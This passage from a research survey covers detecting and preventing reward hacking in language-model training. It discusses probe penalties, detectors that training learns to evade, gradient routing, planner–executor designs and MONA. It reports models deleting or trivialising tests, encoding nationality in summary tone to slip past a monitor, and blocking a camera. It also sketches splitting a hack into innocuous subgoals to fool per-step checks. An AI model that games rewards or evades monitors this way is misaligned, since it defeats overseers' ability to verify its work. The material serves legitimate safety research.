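Before these changes, the probe had no effect in either environment. It remained weak in the biographies because it caught only about 30% of the invented facts that emerged in training, compared with 68% of the hacks in the probe's own training data. Flagging more attempts and using a better judge were essential to the judge's success there. But easier problems and filtering made the probe's results slightly worse, so not every lesson from coding applied to the biographies. Wong and colleagues stress that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. All of these results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning.

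### HACKTRACE scores as a penalty

Jiang and colleagues had more success. They trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps on programming problems whose tests the model could not edit, and subtracted the activation detector's score, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. GPT-5.4 checked which programs had passed the visible tests by cheating. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of the passing programs had. With λ at 2 or 10, that share fell to between 1% and 5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%.

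Unlike the probe in the follow-up, these detectors had the advantage of learning from thousands of examples of the same kinds of shortcut. The read-only prompt permitted hard-coding, which partly explains the high rate of cheating without a penalty. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the penalty works against a shortcut that the prompt forbids. The baseline is also uncertain because the paper gives both 85% and 93% for the same setting, though this difference is small compared with the effect of the penalty.

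Most results at low weights come from a mixed set of problems, some of which have an incorrect visible test that no honest program can pass. The table compares the activation detector with the self-report probe, which reads the model's activations after an added question about honesty.

| Penalty weight λ | Cheating, activation detector | Cheating, self-report probe | Honest passes, activation detector | Honest passes, self-report probe |
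|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

The cheating rate is a share of the programs that passed, and the honest pass rate is a share of all attempts. At λ = 0.5, the activation penalty had almost no effect, as the arithmetic above predicts. The self-report penalty did better even though the same arithmetic applies to it, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain why. At λ = 1, longer training eliminated cheating under the activation penalty, but about half of the passing programs still cheated under the self-report penalty.

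Some honest passes were still incorrect programs, with ordinary bugs that the visible tests didn't catch. With a strong penalty, only 16% to 17% of attempts passed the hidden tests honestly, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty.

### A word-based detector fails

Jiang and colleagues also tried a penalty from a detector based on word frequencies. Before training, the detector had an AUC of 0.953 on the main test set. By step 240 of training, its AUC on the model's own passing programs had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually ranked cheating programs below honest ones. Of 344 shortcuts later in training, 339 scored below 0.5. Most no longer contained the comments that had revealed earlier shortcuts. Of the passing programs, 46% cheated. The shortcuts came mainly from a few runs, so the size of the failure is uncertain.

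The activation detector, which had no role in these runs, flagged 96% of the same shortcuts. This agrees with the earlier check, which found that it didn't depend on telltale words. But the programs had changed in response to training with the word detector, so the result doesn't show how well the activation detector would work if it were the one used in training. The penalty runs are a more direct test. In those runs, one version of the detector became somewhat less reliable for a time but didn't fail. Its AUC on passing programs was 0.999 at the start, 0.89 between steps 121 and 240, and 0.98 later.

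A detector can stay effective during training without reading activations. Between steps 140 and 240, the penalty based on 22 static features of the code and tests kept cheating at 1.2%, with 33% honest passes. The activation detector kept cheating at 0.5%, with 24.5% honest passes. A model can easily remove comments without breaking the program, but hiding the expected outputs is harder when the shortcut is to print them.

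### When the penalty falls on honest code

Cheating can also disappear because the model stops submitting programs. Late in training at λ = 10, one version of the self-report probe scored honest programs high enough that their penalty averaged 2 points, while passing the tests earned only 1. An honest program that passed could therefore receive less reward than submitting nothing.

In ten runs continued with this penalty, the share of attempts with an empty solution file rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, and honest passes fell to 2%. The judge found no cheating at step 360, so someone tracking only the cheating rate would have considered the penalty a complete success. Ten matching runs with the activation penalty still had about 22% honest passes.

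The problem came from how this probe scored honest code, not from self-report probes in general. When Jiang and colleagues used another self-report probe, trained on more complete labels, the honest pass rate was still 26% late in training, which matched the activation detector within the margin of error. Tracking false alarms on honest work during training would have revealed the problem well before the model stopped writing code.

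### A shortcut score in the advantage

Wu and Tang built a penalty from their shortcut direction, which needs no labelled hacks. They project an attempt's activation onto the direction to get a score $s_i$, and compare it with the other attempts in the group:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\, 0.1)}.$$

Here $\bar s$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_s$ its standard deviation. Only attempts with above-average scores lose reward. In the better of two versions, the new reward for such an attempt is

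$$r_i' = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big),$$

where σ(z) is the function that linear probes use to produce a probability, and α sets the strength. GRPO then computes the advantage from these rewards. The change has to come before this step, so that the group's mean and standard deviation include the penalty.

At z = 1, where σ(z) is 0.73, raising α from 1 to 2 makes a successful hack less rewarding than a program that merely compiles, which earns 0.5. The hack earns 3.5 before the penalty, but its reward falls to 0.94 with α = 1 and to −1.62 with α = 2. In the experiments with Phi-4-mini, the hack rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, and stronger penalties brought little further improvement.

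| Method | Phi hack rate | Phi problems solved | Llama hack rate | Llama problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| LLM judge as penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Fixed deduction per unit of z | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplied reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Wu and Tang measured the share of problems solved without access to the tests, so hacking can't have inflated those figures. Phi solved 15.2% after ordinary training without the loophole. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a general instruction to look for exploits, came fairly close to the best method and did much better than the fixed deduction based on the same direction. How the score entered the reward mattered at least as much here as whether it came from activations or text. The multiplied reward also cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from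 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B.

However, the paper describes the score as coming from the last token of the *prompt*. A language model computes that token's activation before it writes anything, so every attempt at the same prompt would get the same score. Every z would then be 0, and no attempt would lose any reward. Since hacking did fall sharply, the experiments presumably used a token from the response, but the paper does not specify which one.

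Comparing scores only within a group has another weakness. If every attempt in a group hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. Training would then favour hacks with a weaker shortcut signal, which could gradually make the direction less useful as a detector.

### Probes kept out of the reward

A developer can use one detector in training and keep another only for checking the result. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* tests a version of this with open models that write their reasoning before acting. The reward combined success at the task with the verdict of a monitor that read the reasoning. Models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to hack. This happened both on programming problems that had honest solutions and on a second task, Largest Island, where only hacking earned any reward.

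Linear probes on activations from the reasoning still had high recall after the text monitor had failed. As described in the study, the reward was based on the task and the text monitor, not the probes. The result therefore supports using probes as a separate check, but doesn't show that they would keep working if training penalised what they flagged. Recall also doesn't measure how many honest runs the probes would flag.

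The activation detector that caught 96% of the hacks missed by the word-based detector also had no influence on that training. Such a check stays independent only if developers don't act on it too directly. If they repeatedly discard models that the probe flags, they select for models that the probe fails to catch, although more weakly than a penalty would.

### Gradient routing

A penalty discourages flagged hacks, and a filter throws them away. *Gradient routing* trains on them but confines what the model learns to parameters that developers can later remove. Ward and colleagues developed a version for language models called GRAFT. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to each of its layers, a *retain adapter* for wanted behaviour and a *forget adapter* for unwanted behaviour. Training then works as follows:

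1. The model attempts problems with both adapters switched on, and earns the ordinary proxy reward.
2. A monitor flags some of the attempts as hacks.
3. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, with double strength. All other attempts update both adapters.
4. In separate *anchor* problems, the model works with only the retain adapter, which practises the configuration that developers will deploy.
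5. After training, developers remove the forget adapter.

If $L_U$, $L_F$ and $L_A$ are the training losses on unflagged, flagged and anchor attempts, the gradients (the directions in which training changes the parameters) are

$$g_{\text{retain}} = \nabla\,(L_U + 0 \cdot L_F + L_A), \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = \nabla\,(L_U + 2L_F).$$

Because the monitor never changes an attempt's reward, a hack earns the same reward whether or not the monitor catches it, which removes the incentive to evade detection.

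Ward and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on a number game. The model has to combine given integers into an expression that equals a target, and return both its solution and the function that tests it. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first of these hacks. When training penalised this hack, the model stopped using it but removed the single-use rule in about 26% of attempts, which a developer relying on the monitor would not have seen.

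With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Removing the forget adapter reduced hacking of every kind to nearly zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both adapters learned from every attempt, removing one still left a hacking rate of about 22%, so the routing was necessary to bring hacking close to zero.

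It is unclear why the undetected hacks disappeared too, since any that occurred would have updated both adapters. In the number game they never became common, apparently because the model already earned its reward from the detectable hack. That can't explain the result in some of the toy environments, where undetectable hacks continued throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter may learn about hacking in general from the flagged examples, leaving the retain adapter less to learn from unflagged ones, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

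They also applied the method to Qwen3-32B, training it to imitate recorded runs on command-line tasks instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of those runs contained hacks, and the monitor labelled only a fifth of the hacks. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the resulting model never did, while a model trained only on honest runs cheated on about 30% of them. Without such a prompt, most methods had hack rates below about 5%, so the method's advantage was much less clear. They did only one training run for each method.

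Useful skills may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and models trained with GRAFT often solved fewer problems than models trained with a penalty. If the model starts hacking in every attempt, it has no honest attempts to learn from. Undetected hacks may remain after the adapter is removed if they have little in common with the detected ones. Without anchor problems, performance fell to almost zero in two of the six toy environments, although it didn't change significantly in the number game.

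Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties lead to undetected hacking. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors followed simple rules with known blind spots. They did not test an LLM judge or measure how often penalties fail in ordinary training. The results show that routing can work where a penalty fails, but not how often a developer would need it.

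## Policies split into a planner and executors

Gradient routing divides a model's parameters so that developers can remove the part that learned to hack. Another proposal is to divide the decisions between a planner, which sets subgoals, and one or more executors, which choose the actions to achieve them. This is called a *hierarchical* or *decomposed policy*, and it lets a monitor read the subgoals as well as the actions. Researchers first built such policies to speed up learning, not to prevent reward hacking, but how they reward the planner and executors affects which of them can gain from a hack.

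### Managers and sub-managers

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) trained a hierarchy of managers to find a goal in a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and assigned a manager to every area at every level. A manager can order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search the current area. Only the lowest level moves the agent.

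Under a rule called *reward hiding*, a sub-manager earns a reward for carrying out its order, whether or not the order was sensible. A sub-manager ordered to the area to the south earns a reward for getting there even when the goal lies to the north. It earns nothing for going elsewhere, even if that completes its manager's own task. The lower levels can therefore learn to move around before the agent has found the goal. Under a second rule, *information hiding*, managers receive only as much detail about the maze as their own choices require, and sub-managers have no information about the task their manager has received.

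The system was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning at first, because it wasted many moves on orders it could not carry out. Later it learned much faster, though Dayan and Hinton caution that they made little effort to tune either method.

Managers also learn only from moves that followed their orders. Under this rule, a planner in the coding example that ordered a repair would learn nothing from a reward the executor got by deleting the test. The rule works in the maze because a program can check exactly whether the agent entered the southern area, but checking whether code has been repaired is much harder.

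*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) relaxes reward hiding. Its Worker, the part that acts, maximises

$$R_t + \alpha R_t^I,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward from the environment, $R_t^I$ is an intrinsic reward for following the Manager's goal, and α sets the weight of the intrinsic reward.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, describe a more general building block, the *option*. An option has three parts: the situations in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions, and a rule giving the probability of stopping in each situation. For example, an option for opening a door can start when a door is present. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. A higher-level policy chooses among options the way an ordinary policy chooses among actions.

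To train an option towards a subgoal, Sutton and colleagues assign a value g(s′) to each situation s′ in which it may end. If an option o starts in situation s and ends after k steps, its expected value is

$$V_g^o(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k g(s')\right],$$

where the r's are rewards from the environment and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In one experiment, an option learned to leave a room by a particular hallway. Ending in that hallway was worth 1, and ending in the other hallway or anywhere else outside the room was worth 0.

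| Design | What sets the subgoals | What acts | What the acting part is rewarded for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal reinforcement learning | Managers | The lowest level | Carrying out its order |
| FeUdal Networks | The Manager | The Worker | Following the goal, plus the environment's reward |
| Options with subgoals | The designer | The option's policy | Ending in a valued situation, plus the environment's reward |

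Sutton and colleagues point out that researchers can examine and change the policies of options, so options are not black boxes. But they take the subgoals as given and do not settle where good ones come from.

### Checking an action against its subgoal

Suppose the bug in the coding example is in the parser, the part of the program that interprets its input. A planner writes three subgoals: reproduce the failure, repair the parser, and run the tests. During the second, the executor issues a command to delete the failing test. Deleting a test can't repair a parser, so a monitor given only the subgoal and the command can detect the mismatch and block the command before it runs.

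An agent without a planner might have only the instruction to fix the bug and make the tests pass, which could justify many different edits. With a narrower subgoal, such as repairing the parser, a monitor can apply a simple rule that the executor may edit only the parser's source file during that step. Checking this rule doesn't require a language model, and the wording of the executor's reasoning can't trigger an alarm.

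Reward hiding could also remove some of the incentive to cheat. If the executor is rewarded only for repairing the parser, it gains nothing by making the test suite pass in some other way. This advantage shrinks if the executor also earns the environment's reward, as in FeUdal Networks. Suppose the intrinsic reward is weighted by α, and deleting the test earns an environment reward of 1 but no intrinsic reward. An honest attempt earns an intrinsic reward of 1, and with probability q it also passes the tests and earns an environment reward of 1. Its average total is q + α, compared with 1 for deletion, so honest work earns more on average only if α is greater than 1 − q. If the executor can fix the bug one time in five, α must exceed 0.8.

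Separate modules may also make faults easier to locate. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) trains a planner that decides what to search for and an answerer that writes the result. A low score for the final answer could result from a weak plan or from a strong plan carried out badly. The study therefore trains the planner first, with rewards that depend only on its plan, and then trains the answerer with the planner fixed.

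### A proxy for every subgoal

Reward hiding helps only if the system can measure whether the executor achieved its subgoal. Running the parser's tests is the obvious way to check whether the executor repaired the parser, but it brings back the original loophole. An option that stops when no parser test fails would also stop after the executor deletes the failing test, and count the subgoal as achieved. Limiting edits to the parser's source file would prevent this deletion, but the executor could still write special cases for the visible test inputs in that file.

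Each subgoal reward is thus a new proxy. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the manager's message directly defines the worker's reward, for example by rewarding it for being close to one of three objects. Distance is easy to measure, but the rewards for language-model agents are often less closely tied to what the designer wants. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* designed its plans so that the reward could target properties such as the number of branches and how distinct the search queries are. A planner might therefore learn to add distinct but useless queries. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) rewards the executor partly for using the right format and making a successful tool call, which an executor could do by calling a tool it didn't need. Neither hack is known to have occurred.

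People can make the rewards more specific. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) derives rewards for the planner and the executors from written specifications of how people want the agent to behave. These rewards can still omit something that matters. An overseer could also approve each step instead of scoring its result, which changes what the executor learns to pursue.

The planner can still hack its own reward even when the completion of each subgoal is measured perfectly. If the planner earns a proxy reward for passing tests, it can learn to write the subgoal "remove the outdated parser test". The executor then deletes the test as instructed, and a monitor that compares the action with the subgoal finds no mismatch. Detecting this hack requires comparing the subgoal with the original task and judging whether the test really was outdated.

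### Subgoals that people can't read

In the maze, "move south" has an obvious meaning, but in FeUdal Networks the Manager's goal is a vector that gives a direction in the network's internal representation of the situation. A person can't tell from a list of several hundred numbers whether deleting a test fits the goal. Someone could train a probe to translate the vectors, but it would have the same weaknesses as other probes.

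Many recent agents use ordinary language instead. *CoDA* (2025) describes several that split a task into written subtasks, but warns that an executor built separately from its planner may fail to follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) also found that the handoff from planner to executor is an important source of failure. A sensible written plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent acted sensibly.

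Training can also change what a subgoal means to the executor. Dayan and Hinton note that their sub-managers need not understand their orders at first. After training, an order's meaning is its effect on what the sub-manager does. If training rewards an executor for passing tests whenever it receives the words "repair the parser", the executor may learn to treat them as an order to make the tests pass, while the planner's text looks as reassuring as before.

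### A hack spread over several steps

A planner could also divide a hack into subgoals that each look like housekeeping:

1. Move old parser tests into an archive folder.
2. Set the test program to skip archived files.
3. Run the test suite and report the result.

Every action matches its subgoal, and a software team might reasonably ask for any of the three, but together they stop the failing test from running. Information hiding makes this kind of hack harder to notice, because each executor receives only its own subgoal and has no information about what the others are doing. A monitor that checks one step at a time has the same limitation. It can detect that the failing test was among those moved only by reading the whole trajectory, as an ordinary behavioural monitor does.

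### Which module caused the failure

Tracing a fault to a module is also hard, because the visible failure may be a late consequence of an earlier mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point and attributes the failure to the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome, if the run had continued from there. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead attributes it to the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

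The module at fault can depend on which of these definitions is used. Suppose the planner writes "get the parser tests to pass" and the executor permanently deletes the failing test. If a clearer subgoal would have led the executor to repair the parser honestly, the planner is at fault under the first definition. The executor is at fault under the second, because it could still have repaired the parser after receiving the vague subgoal, and failure became unavoidable only when it deleted the test.

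Finding the step also takes a lot of human effort, according to *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The paper tests whether language models can do it instead, showing them the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in successively smaller halves until one step remains. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) scores such methods on whether they name the right agent and the right step. In a system with one planner and one executor, a method that always blames the executor could score well on naming the agent without locating any hacks.

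All these methods start with a run that has failed. A successful hack passes the grader, so a detector has to flag it before these methods can be used to find the module responsible.

### Mechanistically Interpretable Task Decomposition

The most direct proposal to use a hierarchy against reward hacking comes from November 2025. Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Horcrux*, introduce Mechanistically Interpretable Task Decomposition (MITD), which has three kinds of module:

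- The **Planner** has 12 layers and turns the input into goal vectors at several levels of detail.
- The **Coordinator** has 8 layers and passes these goals through narrow *bottlenecks*, vectors with fewer numbers that are meant to be easier to interpret.
- Four **Executors**, with 6 layers each, combine the goals with the input tokens to do the low-level work.

Another component, the Consistency Monitor, is meant to make sure the Executors agree, and a separate network combines their outputs. The modules follow the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The Planner's goals are vectors, so a person could not read one directly and compare it with an action. Sahoo and Junkin instead offer diagrams of the network's attention and activations.

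Sahoo and Junkin report in their abstract that splitting tasks into 12 to 25 steps reduced reward hacking by 34% across four kinds of failure. They also claim there that the approach detects hacking more effectively than monitoring behaviour after the fact. In their results, hacking peaks at about 4 to 8 steps and is lowest at about 12 to 25. They suggest that a coarse split constrains the model too little and that a very fine one adds noise.

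They call the pattern an inverted U, meaning that hacking is also lower than at the peak when there are fewer than 4 steps. Too little constraint can't explain the lower rate there. If the pattern is real, splitting a task into a handful of steps could lead to more hacking than barely splitting it at all.

### The evidence behind the 34%

The 34% reduction appears only in the abstract, without a baseline. It could be relative to the peak at 4 to 8 steps, a model that doesn't split the task, or something else. The baseline matters because any curve with a peak will show a reduction from that peak.

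The curve is hard to reconcile with the published settings. The configuration lists four levels of decomposition (2, 4, 8 and 16). If these are step counts, only 16 falls between 12 and 25, so a single setting supports the whole "optimal" range. Sahoo and Junkin don't explain how they measured hacking at other depths.

The title refers to embodied AI, meaning systems such as robots that act in a physical or simulated world, but the experiment includes no embodied task. Sahoo and Junkin trained MITD on 1,000 samples from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies from an AI assistant, and tested it on 50 more. They don't say whether the modules began with pretrained weights. If the modules were trained from scratch, 1,000 conversations would be far too few for them to learn fluent English, let alone to exploit a reward.

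The paper reports between 0 and about 25 test samples for each category of hacking. With 25 samples, a fall from 12 hacks to 8 would be a 33% reduction, so four samples could account for an effect of the reported size. According to the paper's checklist, there was no need to report statistical significance.

It is also unclear what counted as a hack. Sahoo and Junkin classify a layer's activity by its mean activation μ and a detection score s:

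$$\text{category} = \begin{cases} \text{reward tampering} & \text{if } \mu > \tau_r \text{ and } s > \gamma_r,\\ \text{specification gaming} & \text{if } \mu > \tau_s \text{ and } s > \gamma_s,\\ \text{normal} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The thresholds (the τ's and γ's) come from validation data, and the paper gives no method for calculating s. The rule doesn't cover the other two kinds of failure, mesa-optimization (a trained model pursuing an objective of its own) and deceptive alignment (a model behaving well to hide a different goal). No independent label, such as a human judgment of the reply, confirms that a flagged sample is a hack, so the measured hacking rate could fall just because splitting the task changed the activations.

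| Measure on the test set | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | −0.009 | 0.023 |
| True reward | −0.005 | 0.044 |
| Agreement between Executors | 0.164 | 0.000 |
| Correlation of proxy and true reward | −0.283 | 0.000 |

A correlation of −0.283 means that samples with a higher proxy reward tended to have a slightly lower true reward. A bad proxy would probably produce this pattern, and the paper gives no figure for a model without decomposition, so the correlation isn't evidence that MITD reduced hacking. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.52 to −0.01 if it comes from the 50 test samples. The paper also doesn't define the true reward, and HH-RLHF contains only people's preferences between replies.

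### Diagrams that can't locate a hack

Some of the diagrams can't show what Sahoo and Junkin use them for. One is a landscape of reward-hacking risk across layers and time, in which peaks are supposed to mark dangerous regions. For each time t, they calculate the gap between the proxy and true rewards, $S_t$, and a risk $H_t$, which is 1 minus the agreement between Executors. They then copy both values to every layer ℓ:

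$$S_{t,\ell} = S_t, \qquad H_{t,\ell} = H_t.$$

All layers have the same values by construction, so the map can't identify the layer where a hack arises. The agreement score didn't vary on the test set either, which would make the risk 0.836 everywhere.

Another diagram uses arrows to show how attention flows through the text. Each arrow starts at a token where an attention weight exceeds 0.5 and ends exactly eight tokens later, so its endpoint doesn't show where the model attended.

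A third diagram shows the effect of intervening in different layers, with layers 3 to 7 reported as the most sensitive. Such interventions could provide causal evidence, as steering does, but the configuration lists them only at layers 3, 6 and 9, and the paper gives no numbers for their effect on hacking.

Sahoo and Junkin give no experimental evidence for their claim to beat behavioural monitoring. They don't report running a behavioural monitor in either the main text or the appendix, and the table in the main text compares approaches only by their features. In the appendix's checklist, they describe their work as a position paper, which is a fairer description than the abstract gives.

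### What Sahoo and Junkin concede

Sahoo and Junkin acknowledge many of these problems. They say that the best depth may depend on the task, that the thresholds may fit the validation data too closely, and that the results may not transfer to larger models. They also note that they can use their diagrams to analyse a run only after it has finished, and that reward hacking often comes from interactions between modules, which their tree diagram of failures leaves out.

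Sahoo and Junkin's most important caveat is that the link between depth and hacking is only a correlation. They suggest it could reflect "simple capacity bottlenecking". If splitting the task limits how much information reaches the Executors, the model may hack less because it can do less of anything. They report no test of the model's ordinary abilities like those in the steering experiments. They plan to train on at least 10,000 samples, test on at least 500, and measure the effect of each module separately from that of depth.

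### Later work on modules and reward hacking

No later study appears to have directly tested how splitting a policy into a planner and executors affects reward hacking. Work on hierarchical agents usually reports whether they complete the task. *HiPER* (2026), for example, found that before training, instructing a small model to plan and then execute cut its success rate in ALFWorld, the household game, from 8.3% to 2.9%. After training, the same approach generally improved performance. So a hierarchy need not make an agent less capable, but these success rates don't measure its effect on hacking.

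The closest experiment divides a model by role but has no planner that sets subgoals. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate planning problems from English into a formal language. A separate program, the solver, then searches for a plan. The model receives the proxy reward when the solver succeeds, so it can exploit the reward by making the problem easier. If the task is to stack block A on B and B on C, a translation that includes only the goal of putting A on B can also earn the reward.

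The model plays three roles. The Actor writes the translation, the Judge predicts whether the solver will succeed, and the Editor repairs translations that fail. The Actor's reward is 1 if the solver succeeds, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score.

| Training | Solver succeeds | Succeeds with a faithful translation | Unfaithful share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's reward only | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
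| Without the Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| All three roles | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Most of the improvement depends on the Judge, so it seems to come more from including a monitor in the reward than from splitting up the task. The Judge's contribution is surprising because the Judge learns only from the solver's results, and the solver accepts unfaithful translations. Even so, the Judge ranked faithful solutions above unfaithful ones with an AUC of 0.89. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it picks up signs of quality beyond whether the solver succeeds, but they don't identify those signs.

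Two of their results also seem to conflict. On a version of the block problems with disguised names, the Actor and Editor together have a success rate of 0% in one table, but the system without the Judge, apparently the same combination, has a faithful success rate of 13% in another.

Their theory is less favourable to separate modules. The three roles share about 95% of the model's parameters, so most changes that help the Actor exploit its reward also affect the Judge and Editor. With three separate models, the Actor can change without affecting the others. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about small parameter changes, that the largest expected gain from hacking grows with the square root of the number of parameters the Actor can change freely. The Actor's private share is about 1.67% of the model, so giving it its own model would raise this limit roughly eightfold,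 other things being equal.

The experiment doesn't test that prediction. Three separate models solved none of the disguised block problems, which left no successes to check for hacking.

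## Approving each step instead of rewarding the outcome

A developer can also keep a single policy and score each step of a task separately. In the coding example, the agent would receive one reward for a sensible diagnosis and another for a sound edit, instead of a single reward once the tests pass. Researchers call scores for individual steps *process-based feedback* and scores for the final result *outcome-based feedback*.

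### Right answers with wrong working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school maths problems. The outcome-trained version of a 70-billion-parameter language model learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer, whatever the working. The process-trained version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The two gave wrong answers about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). But human raters who checked the working behind right answers found mistakes in 19.8% of the outcome-trained version's solutions and 11.4% of the process-trained version's.

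In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its working said that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". Training scored only the final answer, so better working would not have raised its score.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough. Part of the gap probably comes from the human solutions. When Uesato and colleagues gave the process-trained model further training on final answers, its rate of faulty working rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

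They warn that maths is a favourable case for outcome-based feedback, because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other domains, bad steps can lead to outcomes that are rewarded. For example, an assistant rewarded for overall user satisfaction could steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rated each action separately, the assistant would get no reward for the later change in their preferences.

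This argument requires that later rewards don't count towards earlier steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning they do count, even if someone scores every step.

### The MONA objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned that requirement into a training method, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step i that leads to the highest expected total

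$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\right],$$

where T is the last step and γ, as before, makes later rewards count for less. MONA drops every reward after the current step and adds a different term:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without observing its consequences. The overseer can be a person or another model. Training is myopic because it ignores later rewards, but the agent can still learn long plans if the overseer recognises how each step helps.

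The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two steps are needed for the high reward and neither is enough alone. Suppose an agent can prepare an exploit or work honestly:

| First action | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the exploit | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Work honestly | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favours the exploit because its total reward is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for honest work. Discounting later rewards would change this only if γ were below 0.2. Stepwise training favours honest work because it scores 0, while the exploit scores −0.1.

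With approval included, MONA favours the set-up action only if the overseer's approval of it exceeds their approval of the honest action by more than 0.1. The overseer can prevent this without knowing that the set-up leads to an exploit, as long as the set-up doesn't look clearly better to them than honest work.

MONA has no such effect on the second step, because if the agent happens to take the set-up action, the exploit earns its reward of 1 in a single step.

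### Three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that use language models, both methods used the same scores for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

**Test-driven development.** The agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, turns a programming problem into ten tests, then writes a program and is rewarded for the share of tests it passes. Another copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but isn't told to check whether they cover the whole problem. This score has a weight of only 0.1, so the agent can lose at most 0.1 by writing worse tests, while the program's score can rise by up to 1.

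After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on held-out tests.

In the loan application task, the model first summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, cash flow predicts the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

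The ordinary agent scored above the 0.4 limit by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. One Welsh applicant, marked for acceptance in the data, earned barely more than she spent, and the agent described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent instead warned of very little disposable income. The MONA agent scored close to the limit, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

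In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01. Blocking the camera takes only a few extra moves, so it raises the total reward by almost 1.

The approval came from the values of a policy that does the task as intended. A fully myopic agent left the camera alone, while agents that took more future steps into account were more likely to block it. In another test, MONA trained an agent that always blocked the camera to stop, so it can remove a hack the agent has already learned as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

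### Prevention without detection

The loan monitor read everything the model wrote, yet it gave the ordinary agent a penalty of less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the penalty more weight would have helped little, because the monitor wasn't detecting the hack. MONA used the same monitor but prevented the hack, because the reward for the loan decision never counted towards writing the summary.

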